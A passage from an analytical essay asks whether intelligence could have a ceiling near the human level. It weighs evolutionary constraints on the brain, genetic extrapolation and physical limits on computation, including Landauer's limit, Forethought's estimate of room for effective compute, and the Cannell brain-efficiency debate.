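The second selection effect concerns how intelligent the first technological species is likely to be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (as quoted by readers on Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). He thought we are probably in this position because we got there first rather than because we are the best adapted to it.

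Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?* gives the reasoning. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have changed the brain much since. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and its descendants would be asking these questions with less intelligence than we have. The earlier figures from population genetics support the claim that evolution is too slow, since even a mutation with a 3% advantage would take about 22,000 years to spread to everyone, nearly twice the time since farming began.

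A simple calculation shows how far a species might overshoot the threshold before civilisation starts. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over three million years. At a steady relative rate, a further 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, multiplies brain size by

3^(300,000/3,000,000) = 3^0.1 ≈ 1.12.

If the first *Homo sapiens* were only just capable of civilisation and brains kept growing at that rate until now, our brains would be about 12% larger than the minimum, which is small compared with the differences between living people. Over the 12,000 years since farming began, the same rate adds only 0.4%.

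The calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that brain size is a proxy for intelligence, that it grew steadily, and that there is a sharp threshold. Brain size is estimated to have fallen by 10% over the last 10,000 years, which is more than twenty times the change that the steady rate would predict, and in the opposite direction. Better diets or smaller bodies may have contributed, but evidently brain size can change faster than the long-term average suggests. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, long after our species appeared. This suggests that people had been intelligent enough for some time and that farming depended on something else, perhaps a warmer climate or larger populations.

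These problems make "stupidest possible" too strong, but a weaker version is still plausible. The brain did not have to reach a maximum of intelligence before people could start farming. This removes one argument for a near-human ceiling, that intelligence must have stopped increasing at our level because nothing better was possible. Civilisation may instead have arrived before evolution had gone any further.

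### From the minimum to the maximum

Technically Exists then argues that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows. This argument needs the extra assumption that unrelated causes set the two levels. Without it, being near the minimum doesn't imply that the maximum is far away.

If the causes are unrelated, the earlier calculation over six orders of magnitude applies with civilisation's threshold in place of the human level, and the chance of a ceiling within 10% of that threshold is again about 0.7%. The threshold argument doesn't reduce this figure, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence alongside the principle of mediocrity. But a defender of the near-human ceiling now has to explain something more specific, which is why starting a civilisation should require almost as much intelligence as any system can have.

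The threshold is the intelligence a population needs to develop technology, while the near-human ceiling concerns the most capable individuals, who may already be well above that threshold. Even if Bostrom's claim is entirely right, it doesn't imply that the greatest mathematicians are near the minimum.

Deutsch's theory does connect the minimum for civilisation with the maximum for understanding. If people started building civilisations because they had become universal explainers, and no higher kind of understanding exists, the two levels are the same. Bostrom's threshold then gives no reason to doubt the ceiling, and anyone who doubts it has to dispute Deutsch's claim about universality. Biology could also connect the two levels, if civilisation takes a brain nearly as large as a primate can feed and give birth to. The first species to build a civilisation would then be close to the limit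 for primates. But that limit comes from food and the width of the pelvis, so it would not apply to a computer.

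## Asking what evolution optimised and what held it back

Yudkowsky's third premise, that evolution does not build optimal systems, combines two claims. The first is that natural selection often misses the best design, even when designs are judged by reproductive success. The second is that reproductive success is the wrong standard for this question, because an animal can leave the most descendants without being as intelligent as it could be.

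The human appendix illustrates the first claim. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest why we may still have one in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). Before surgery, appendicitis killed people, often young, so losing the organ would probably have helped. But selection works through small changes, and a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so each step towards losing the organ increases the danger until it is gone. The appendix is therefore stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, though a very different design may be better.

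The second claim can be true even if selection worked perfectly. Brain tissue needs food, and selection stops favouring more of it once the need for extra food reduces the number of descendants by more than the extra intelligence increases it. A larger brain would still be more intelligent. Someone who could get brain tissue with fewer resources could therefore improve even a brain that selection had optimised perfectly.

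Neither claim implies that the improvement would be large. In two hypothetical species, brain size is *b* and each unit of brain lowers reproductive success by *c*. In the first, ability is √*b* and reproductive success is 2√*b* − *cb*. The size that maximises reproductive success is 1/*c*², which gives an ability of 1/*c*. In the second, ability levels off as 1 − e^(−*b*) and reproductive success is 10(1 − e^(−*b*)) − *cb*, so the optimal size gives an ability of 1 − *c*/10. The table scales each species' ability to 1 at the original value of *c*.

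| Cost of brain tissue | Ability, if it grows with the square root of size | Ability, if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 1.06 |
| A tenth | 10 | 1.10 |
| Close to zero | no limit | at most 1.11 |

Two species could each have the brain that is best for reproduction, even if brain tissue that used less energy would make one of them ten times more able and the other barely more able. So knowing that selection did not maximise intelligence doesn't tell us which kind of species we are.

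### Why haven't we evolved it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might improve healthy people. They suggest asking of any proposed improvement why we have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed. A trait that cost our ancestors too much may be affordable now.
- Evolution's standard differs from ours. We value some abilities that did little for reproduction.
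- Evolution could not reach the better design, because biology cannot build it, because selection was stuck at a local optimum, or because there was too little time.

If nobody can give such an answer, they advise suspecting that the improvement has a hidden drawback. The updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), keeps the same three answers.

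This test is more useful than the slogan that evolution is not optimal, because it can count against an improvement as well as for it. If none of the three answers applied to the brain, the best explanation for why we are not more intelligent might be that no more intelligence was available.

### What a brain costs

Changed trade-offs are the easiest answer to support. The brain uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up only about 2% of its mass. For an adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400 kilocalories, so a brain twice as large would need roughly another 400, or about four bananas. Most people in rich countries could easily eat that much more, but a forager would have had to find it every day, including in bad seasons. In newborns the brain takes about 60% of the body's energy, which worsens the competition for food between mother and child.

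A baby's head also has to fit through a pelvis that suits walking upright. Our ancestors could have avoided this problem if more of the brain had grown after birth, but that would have meant a longer childhood, which was much more dangerous then than it is now. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that reliable food and caesarean sections have partly removed these constraints, so a somewhat larger brain might do more good than harm today, even though it didn't for most of our history.

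Wiring also limits brains, and better food does not remove that limit. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 1 metre per second if thin and uninsulated, and at up to about 100 if thick and well insulated. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. If the brain were twice as wide, the signal would take twice as long unless the fibres were faster, and faster fibres take up space that could hold neurons. Doubling the number of neurons would also quadruple the number of connections if each neuron stayed connected to the same share of the others. Brains avoid this by connecting neurons mostly to nearby ones, which leaves fewer direct links between distant regions.

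Some of these costs would also apply to a machine.

| Cost to a brain | Would it bind a machine? |
|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, but the machine can draw on a power station instead of one person's meals |
| Size of the birth canal | No |
| Long childhood | Partly, since training takes time and money, but copies of a trained system don't need to repeat it |
| Space for wiring | Yes, since links between chips also take up space and use power |
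| Signal delay | Yes, but signals in cables travel about two million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres |

Signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so one could cross a building 200 metres wide in a microsecond, 1/15,000 of the 15 milliseconds above. Delay still limits machines, but at a very different size and speed from brains. A modern processor performs thousands of steps in a microsecond, so engineers have to keep parts that often exchange data close together.

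### Abilities that did little for reproduction

Selection had almost no opportunity to improve the brain specifically for mathematics or reading. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and that writing is only about 5,500 years old. We do mathematics and read using abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as speech and keeping track of objects in space.

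Bostrom and colleagues think that relatively minor changes to the brain might make us much better at formal mathematics, though perhaps worse at smelling, finding landmarks or noticing movement. They make a similar point about attention. People once had to watch for predators and enemies while they did other things, whereas an office worker may need to look at a spreadsheet for hours.

These examples suggest that humans have more room for improvement in some fields than in others. Selection probably acted for a long time on the ability to judge what other people want and to win them over, but it can hardly have acted on the ability to prove theorems. If so, the best human mathematicians should be further from the limit in their field than the best negotiators are in theirs. This is a prediction rather than evidence, and it could fail if the general ability behind both skills is already near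 its limit.

### Designs that evolution could not reach

Biology has a narrow range of materials. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and can apply only weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg note that adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that drives most reactions in a cell, so no animal has diamond teeth. They also think evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips to assist the brain.

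They also caution that biology might have reached the same result by another route. Animals couldn't evolve copper wires, but they did evolve insulated nerve fibres, which carry signals much faster than bare ones. Evolution never produced silicon brains, but that doesn't show that silicon can support greater intelligence than neurons can.

Evolution also had little time to improve the brain. Even helpful mutations can take thousands of generations to spread, so many improvements may still have been spreading when farming began, or may never have appeared.

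Natural selection sometimes cannot produce the best combination of genes, even when the right gene is already common. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. In a malarial region everyone would ideally have one copy, but when both parents have one copy, a quarter of their children inherit two. Natural selection cannot prevent this, because each parent passes on one of their two versions of the gene at random, but genetic screening could.

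### Near the limit and far from it

Scientists know both the performance and the physical limit of a few biological parts. The rod cells in the eye, which we use in dim light, respond to single photons. A photon is the smallest possible amount of light of a given colour, so no detector can respond to less. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) sent single photons into people's eyes and found that people detected them more often than by chance.

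An eye that detects single photons more often than chance can still miss many of them. According to *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, estimates of the fewest absorbed photons a person can detect range from a few to several tens. Still, *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* describes the eye as easily comparable to the best artificial detectors available when it was published. Rods are an example of an evolved part that is not far from optimal.

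Most enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, fall well short of the physical limit on their efficiency. Biochemists measure this efficiency by the ratio *k*cat/*K*M, where *k*cat is the number of molecules one enzyme molecule can convert per second when it has plenty to work on, and *K*M is the concentration of those molecules at which it works at half that speed. The ratio has a limit because an enzyme cannot convert molecules faster than it meets them. *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, puts this limit at 10^8 to 10^9 per molar per second.

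Some enzymes come close to the diffusion limit, and textbooks often describe them. In *The moderately efficient enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found that the average one has a kcat/KM ratio of about 10^5, a thousand to ten thousand times lower than the limit. About 60% have ratios between 10^3 and 10^6, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

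Bar-Even and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to weak selection. According to BioNumbers, enzymes in central metabolism, which supplies a cell's energy, convert about 79 molecules a second, compared with about 2.5 for enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes less essential substances. The chemistry of the molecules also matters, since small or oily ones seem harder for an enzyme to bind tightly. A cell could also make up for a slow enzyme by producing more of it. Labourel and Rajon modelled this in *Resource uptake and the evolution of moderately efficient enzymes* (2021) and found that it produces little variation in how enzymes evolve once the model includes the resources used to make protein.

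In dim light, photosynthesis is near the limit of efficiency at its first step, where almost every photon that a leaf's pigments absorb sets an electron moving. Over a year, though, a field of crops typically stores only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches it, which is far from the limit for the whole process. Ordinary solar panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity. The comparison is unfair to plants, which also build and repair themselves and store the energy. Turning the panels' electricity into fuel would reduce their advantage, but probably not eliminate it.

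So although evolution doesn't build optimal systems, it has produced some parts close to a physical limit and others thousands of times below one. Enzyme efficiencies vary over several orders of magnitude, much like the logarithmic spread used earlier to estimate the probability of the near-human ceiling, though that spread was assumed and the variation among enzymes has been measured. But nobody has a measure of thinking comparable to *k*cat/*K*M, so the enzyme figures can't be applied directly to brains.

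Enzymes tend to be closer to their limits where selection has been strong, and this pattern may be more useful than the figures. Eyes have been under strong selection for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps two million at most. Our reasoning is therefore more likely to resemble the average enzyme than the rod cell, although two million years might be enough if the limit were easy to reach.

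### How far could human genes go?

Inherited differences between people offer another way to estimate how much higher human intelligence could go. If thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence slightly, nobody has ever had all the favourable ones. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues from this that human brains could be far better than any that have existed. He estimates in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) that about 10,000 variants account for most of the inherited variation, and that a person with every favourable one would be about 100 standard deviations above the average, compared with about six for John von Neumann.

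The figure of 100 standard deviations is too high because the unfavourable variants are rare. In Hsu's worked example, each occurs at a frequency of 10%, so an average person has 1,000 of the 10,000. Someone three standard deviations above average has about 900. Each standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by about 30 standard deviations. The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu was looking for a difference of about 40 variants per standard deviation, but the noise in his data was at least as large.

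Such a person has never been born because the odds are too small. In the example, the chance of having none of the unfavourable variants is 0.9^10,000, or about one in 10^458, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Selection removes variants with tiny effects very slowly, while new mutations keep adding more. This answers Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why we have not already evolved to be that way.

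The calculation depends on small effects continuing to add up. They do so quite well among living people, according to Hsu, because particular combinations of variants are rare. If two variants each have a frequency of 10%, they occur together only about 1% of the time, so any interaction between them has little effect on the population as a whole. Genes could therefore interact strongly and the differences between people would still look almost additive. But that is also a reason to distrust the extrapolation. In the example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and Hsu extends a straight line from that range to zero, although a straight line fits a short stretch of almost any smooth curve.

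Height shows how this kind of extrapolation can fail. Hsu's estimates for height were about the same as for cognitive ability. A standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so adding 30 would make a man nearly four metres tall. His weight would increase with the cube of his height but the cross-section of his bones only with the square, so he would probably be unable to walk. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and nobody knows at what level it would begin. Thirty standard deviations would also correspond to an IQ of about 550, which is meaningless because IQ only ranks people against one another.

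Plant and animal breeders have had more success than this comparison suggests. Hsu cites an experiment in which more than 100 generations of selection for high or low oil content produced maize strains about 32 standard deviations of the original population apart, with variation still left to select. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month. Breeders have raised that to almost one a day in farm chickens, which is close to the physical limit because a hen takes about a day to form an egg.

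Hsu's argument casts doubt on a near-human ceiling even if the true gain is much smaller than the predicted 30 standard deviations. A quarter of that gain would be 7.5 standard deviations, still above his estimate for von Neumann. For the gain to stay below that estimate, the effects would have to stop adding up almost as soon as they passed the range of people who have lived, which would be a coincidence. However, a moderate gain above von Neumann would still be compatible with a ceiling slightly above the best individuals.

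### Are reasoning errors flaws or economies?

Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that human reasoning has known flaws. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post, applies Bostrom and Sandberg's test to techniques for reasoning better. The test is to explain why, if such a technique helps, people don't already think that way.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have a possible answer. They argue that many apparent errors result from sensible use of limited time and mental effort, an approach they call resource-rational analysis. One example is anchoring, in which people who have just seen a number make an estimate too close to it. Suppose someone starts with an error of 40 and each moment of thought halves it, but a moment is worth spending only if it removes at least 4 units of error. The first three moments remove 20, 10 and 5 units, and a fourth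 would remove only 2.5. The sensible choice is to stop after three, which leaves the estimate biased towards the starting number by 5.

This weakens the claim that the brain is badly designed. The leftover error exists because thinking takes time and energy, not because the method is faulty. An engineer who copied the brain's reasoning and removed the supposed fault might make it slower without making it more useful.

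But by the same explanation, a machine with a lower penalty for computation could be more accurate than a person without having a better method. If the penalty for a moment of thought were 1 unit instead of 4, the same rule would give five moments of thought and an error of only 1.25. The gain on a single estimate is limited, since the error cannot fall below zero, but small errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

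Some biases probably don't save resources. A theorist can make almost any mistake look sensible afterwards by choosing suitable assumptions about the resources needed to avoid it, so these explanations are convincing only when someone has measured those resources independently. Whether an error is a flaw or a way of saving resources, it is only weak evidence about how much more intelligent a mind could be.

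### Trade-offs inside the mind

The constraints on the brain discussed so far have been things like food and the difficulty of birth. A more serious objection to easy improvement is that mental abilities may limit one another, or that too much of an ability may be harmful, and extra food would not solve either problem.

Attention is a good example. Switching tasks too quickly leaves them all unfinished, but never switching wastes time on problems that aren't yielding progress. Suppose that spending *t* minutes on a problem yields 1 − e^(−*t*) units of progress, and that it takes one minute to switch to the next. The average rate of progress is (1 − e^(−*t*))/(*t* + 1), which is highest at about 1.15 minutes. Someone who stayed for three minutes would progress about 25% more slowly. A drug that increased persistence would therefore help a distractible person but slow someone already near the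 best value.

Drug experiments have found something like this. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. Farah and colleagues (2009) gave people on amphetamines a task that involves linking distant ideas. The low performers improved and the high performers got worse.

Other trade-offs are between abilities. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because every change of expression made a face look different. He remembered so much detail that he had trouble recognising what stayed the same, so forgetting may help the rest of us to generalise.

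These cases make it doubtful that increasing one ability in an existing brain would produce a much more intelligent person, but they do not show that the best possible balance is near the human level. If switching in the attention example took a tenth of a minute instead of a whole minute, the trade-off would remain, because it would still be possible to persist for too long. But the best time to persist before switching would fall to about 0.42 minutes, and the highest rate of progress would roughly double.

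People who are better at one mental skill tend to be better at others, which is the pattern behind *g*. This is also evidence against a tight trade-off, because if everyone had reached the best possible balance, being better at one skill would generally mean being worse at another. Most people could therefore be better at many things at once. The very best individuals might be closer to a real trade-off, and the claim of a near-human ceiling is about them. Even so, it would be a trade-off for one brain of a fixed size, and a machine could have separate parts for tasks that interfere with each other.

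### Did language stop the growth of intelligence?

Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 essay in *Philosophy Now*, that natural intelligence has two limits. Before language, he says, group life kept intelligence low. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while the more intelligent chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans escaped this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which allowed groups of thousands.

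Miles thinks culture then took over from natural selection. Selection no longer rewarded greater intelligence, so intelligence stopped increasing, and the same would happen to any species that reached this point. He concludes that beings elsewhere in the universe may have better technology than we do but cannot be naturally more intelligent.

Culture probably did not end selection. Bostrom and Sandberg describe how dairy farming, a cultural practice, led to selection for the ability to digest milk as an adult within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years. Culture could also have strengthened selection for intelligence, for example if people who handled money or laws well had more surviving children. The recent levelling off of brain size does not settle whether it did.

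Even if Miles is right, his theory would describe a plateau in natural evolution rather than a ceiling on intelligence. It would explain why intelligent species everywhere stop near our level, which defenders of a near-human ceiling need to do. But they would stop because selection no longer pushes them further, not because a more intelligent mind is impossible. Nothing in our history would then have tested whether brains could go further, and engineers who want more intelligent machines do not depend on natural selection to reward intelligence.

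## Estimating the room that physics and computation leave

Engineers don't need natural selection to reward intelligence, but their machines have to obey physics, which could in principle impose a ceiling. Yudkowsky thought that physics leaves plenty of room. In the 2007 comment where he made his argument about evolution, he also claimed that a brain could run a million times faster than ours.

### Could a brain run a million times faster?

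Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, gives most of the figures needed to check this in *Brain Efficiency*.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | 100 metres per second | about half the speed of light | machine 1.5 million times faster |
| Switching rate | up to 1,000 per second | about a billion per second | machine a million times faster |
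| Power for similar raw computation | 10 watts | 300 watts, for a graphics chip of 2021 | machine uses 30 times more |
| Memory | about 10^15 bits | less than a thousandth of what a brain-sized network needs, on one such chip | brain holds over 1,000 times more |
| Size | about 1.35 litres | anything up to a large building | no fixed ratio |

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser gives a higher ratio of signal speeds, four million. He divides the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 million metres per second, by 75 metres per second for a nerve fibre. This slightly favours machines, but the ratio stays above a million with any reasonable figures.

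The speeds of signals and switches would therefore allow a brain to run a million times faster, but the energy required is a problem. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts. If each operation takes as much energy as it does now, running a million times faster would take 10 megawatts. He calculates that a brain-sized device drawing that much power would become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

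Engineers could spread the device out to cool it, but its signals would then have further to go. A signal at two-thirds of the speed of light would cross a device 10 metres wide in 50 nanoseconds, while the fastest nerve fibres need 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. The larger device could still be about 30,000 times faster than a brain, if we ignore the extra energy that longer wires use. Data centres already draw far more than 10 megawatts, so the power is available. To get the full factor of a million in something the size of a brain, engineers would also have to make each operation use much less energy.

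Existing hardware is better suited to running many minds than one fast mind. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021 to fit into memory, and that those chips could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. He also argues that, for a given power supply, a slow machine with a huge memory is more useful than a fast one with a small memory. If he is right, the brain's slowness is partly a sensible tradeoff, and a designer who prioritized speed would have to give up some memory for the same power.

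A mind that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, but it would still have to wait for experiments. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, the fast mind would need a year and five minutes, or about a tenth of the time. Speed also would not help with a problem that the mind could not solve in any amount of time.

### Landauer's limit

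The least energy an operation could use depends on the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information. Rolf Landauer published this limit at IBM in 1961.

A bit can be in either of two states. Once a computer has reset it to 0, whatever it was before, only one state is possible. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings fall, so the surroundings must make up for the loss. Physicists measure the number of states *W* by the entropy, *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one lowers the entropy by *k* ln 2. To raise the entropy of surroundings at temperature *T* by the same amount, the computer has to release heat of at least

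*Q* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. The limit applies only to erasure. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

### Twenty-three orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit in a wider estimate. Forethought, a research organisation, presents it as a rough note. The note measures the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A program that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result therefore counts as a tenfold increase. The estimate has three parts, each in orders of magnitude:

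- **Software, about 12.** Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 basic arithmetical operations. It assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 to train. If an operation in the machine is as useful as one in the brain, the machine is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for improvements on the brain, which gives 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.
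- **Chips, about 6.** An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 erasures to cover the steps in between. Landauer's limit then permits 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude fewer. Only about 2 of these seem reachable with chips of the present kind.
- **Chip production on Earth, about 5.** AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these make a factor of 300,000.

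The total is 23 orders of magnitude. Solar power collected in space could add about 9 more.

About 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude for software would only bring machines up to the brain's learning efficiency. Those gains would still be valuable, because a machine can train on much more computation than a person gets in a lifetime. At the brain's efficiency, 10^29 operations would amount to 100,000 lifetimes of learning. But these gains give no reason to think that anything could learn more efficiently than a brain.

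The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which Forethought takes from a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden, would come from improving on the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and better material could teach them more. Brains have to work within biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. People also differ a good deal from one another, and evolution is a blind search that is unlikely to have found the best algorithm.

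That last reason is Yudkowsky's third premise, and the biological constraints are also part of the argument that evolution was not building the most intelligent brain possible. Anyone who has already counted those points against a near-human ceiling cannot count this part of Forethought's estimate as separate confirmation. The estimate is also very uncertain, since 4 and 10 orders of magnitude differ by a factor of a million. The figures for chips and electricity do not rely on evolution, so they are better independent evidence, but they cover only how much computation people could buy.

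None of this determines how soon anyone could use the room. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. At that threefold rate, software alone would need about 25 years to add 12 orders of magnitude. Growth could stop much earlier if improvements become too hard to find or the money runs out.

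### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the factor is about ten for a computer of the brain's size. If Cannell is right, a machine of that size that matched the brain's energy efficiency could not become much more efficient.

Cannell reaches this figure by adding energy requirements that the simple formula leaves out. He gives them in electronvolts (eV), a very small unit of energy. Landauer's limit is about 0.02 eV.

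- A bit held with only 0.02 eV would be wrong almost half the time, because random heat would flip it. Cannell thinks that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV.
- A synapse, the junction between two neurons, combines signals by letting many charged particles through. Cannell puts the minimum for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 eV.
- He treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, and argues that a signal must lose energy at every piece.

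He finds some support in Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). Merkle's estimate of the energy a nerve signal uses to travel a millimetre is only about twice the minimum in Cannell's model of wires.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes all three energy requirements. Holding a bit reliably does take more energy, but a computer erasing the bit could recover everything above Landauer's minimum instead of turning it into heat. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times below Cannell's figure, and no law of physics requires the brain's method. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

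Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit when they erase it, and he agreed that he should say so more consistently. This much narrower claim is about the machines people know how to build, and a future inventor could overcome the limit without breaking the second law of thermodynamics.

Cannell's model of wires also did badly in a contest that offered prizes for checking his work. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes an objection by Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, that the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises along the whole length at practically the same time. Neighbouring pieces never hold different bits, so the signal is not copied from piece to piece and Landauer's limit does not apply at each of them. Another objection used data for a real coaxial cable 100 metres long, which turns 0.906 watts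 of a 1-watt signal into heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell had given about 10 as the theoretical minimum.

The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but became "much more skeptical". Cannell helped pay for the prizes.

Specialists' views also differ. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert, co-author of the "no free lunch" theorems, seems closer to Cannell's view. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he presumes that evolution has heavily optimised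 the brain for thermodynamic efficiency because it uses so much energy. He also has little hope for reversible computing.

Both could be right, because evolution may have found one of the most efficient brains that cells can build, even though cells are far from the most efficient material for computing. The critics have the better case about what the laws of physics allow, but Cannell may still be right that engineers will find it hard to beat the brain's energy efficiency in the next few decades.

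Even if he is, a limit on the energy per operation does not limit how many operations a machine can perform. A one-gigawatt power station could supply 100 million devices that each used 10 watts. Cannell thinks that the world's power supply in the near future could support up to a trillion brain-scale systems at that efficiency. When a critic attributed to him the view that AI cannot reach extreme superhuman levels, he replied that he certainly did not believe it. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could rewrite its own software and become vastly more capable almost overnight on the same hardware.

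Cannell's claim about efficiency also excludes the methods that people learn for discovering theories or reasoning about investments. He accepts there is a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. This fits the earlier suggestion that humans are furthest from the limit in skills that did little for our ancestors' reproduction.

### How much ability does more computation bring?

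Nobody knows how much ability each increase in computation would add far above the human level, so twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute might make a machine a trillion times more capable or hardly more capable at all.

Let *C* be effective compute as a multiple of what a human-level system uses, and let *A* be ability on a scale where the human level is 1. With logarithmic returns,

*A* = 1 + *a* log₁₀ *C*,

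so every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount, *a*. With power-law returns,

*A* = *C*^*b*,

so every tenfold increase multiplies ability by the same factor, 10^*b*. The table shows ability after 4, 12 and 23 orders of magnitude.

| Rate of return | 4 orders | 12 orders | 23 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, *a* = 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| Logarithmic, *a* = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
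| Power law, *b* = 0.1 | 2.5 | 16 | 200 |
| Power law, *b* = 0.5 | 100 | 1 million | 300 billion |

In the top row, a civilisation could use every order of magnitude in Forethought's estimate and end up with a mind only 23% above the human level. There would then be a near-human ceiling in practice, even though physics allows far more computation. In the bottom row, even the most cautious figure for improving on the brain, 4 orders of magnitude, gives a system a hundred times as able as a human.

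The rate of return also affects the prior probability of a near-human ceiling. If *b* is 0.1, Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of computation for software are only 1.2 orders of ability. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a 3.4% chance of a ceiling within 10% of the human level, and a 25% chance of one within double that level. The earlier calculation gave a 0.3% chance of a ceiling within 10% because it used a range of 12 orders of ability.

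Genewein and colleagues report that the performance of AI systems has often improved with computation according to approximate power laws, though some of these laws have broken down. They leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective compute would make capability grow linearly, exponentially, or at some rate in between. In the 2013 report on brain evolution, Yudkowsky also treated the returns on investing in better thinking as an open question.

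The choice of scale is a problem for measured performance too. As with the document checker, the same improvement can look tiny when measured by accuracy but large when measured by the length of job a system can finish without a mistake.

Recent models of self-improving AI mostly avoid the problem. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that many of them track how efficiently an AI uses computation, because intelligence is so difficult to measure. They therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Forethought regards this as something of a lower bound, since developers could also work on making each system more intelligent.

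This lower bound counts against the top row of the table. Where efficiency gains apply to running a system as well as training it, extra computation can always be used to run more copies, which may together outperform any individual even if no copy improves. More copies may still add little on some problems, since a thousand researchers may duplicate one another's work or all miss the same idea.

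### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to a superintelligence of any design. None of these limits refers to humans, so if one falls near the human level, that is because of the particular task.

The physical limits on computation include the speed of light, Landauer's limit and Bremermann's limit, which restricts how fast matter can process information to about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. On Cannell's figures, a brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses that each operate once every two seconds, which makes 10^14 operations per second. Even if each operation counts as ten bits, Bremermann's limit for an object of the brain's mass is about 35 orders of magnitude higher. Nobody knows how to build anything that approaches this limit, so it is a poor guide to what real machines can do, but it is certainly not just above the human level.

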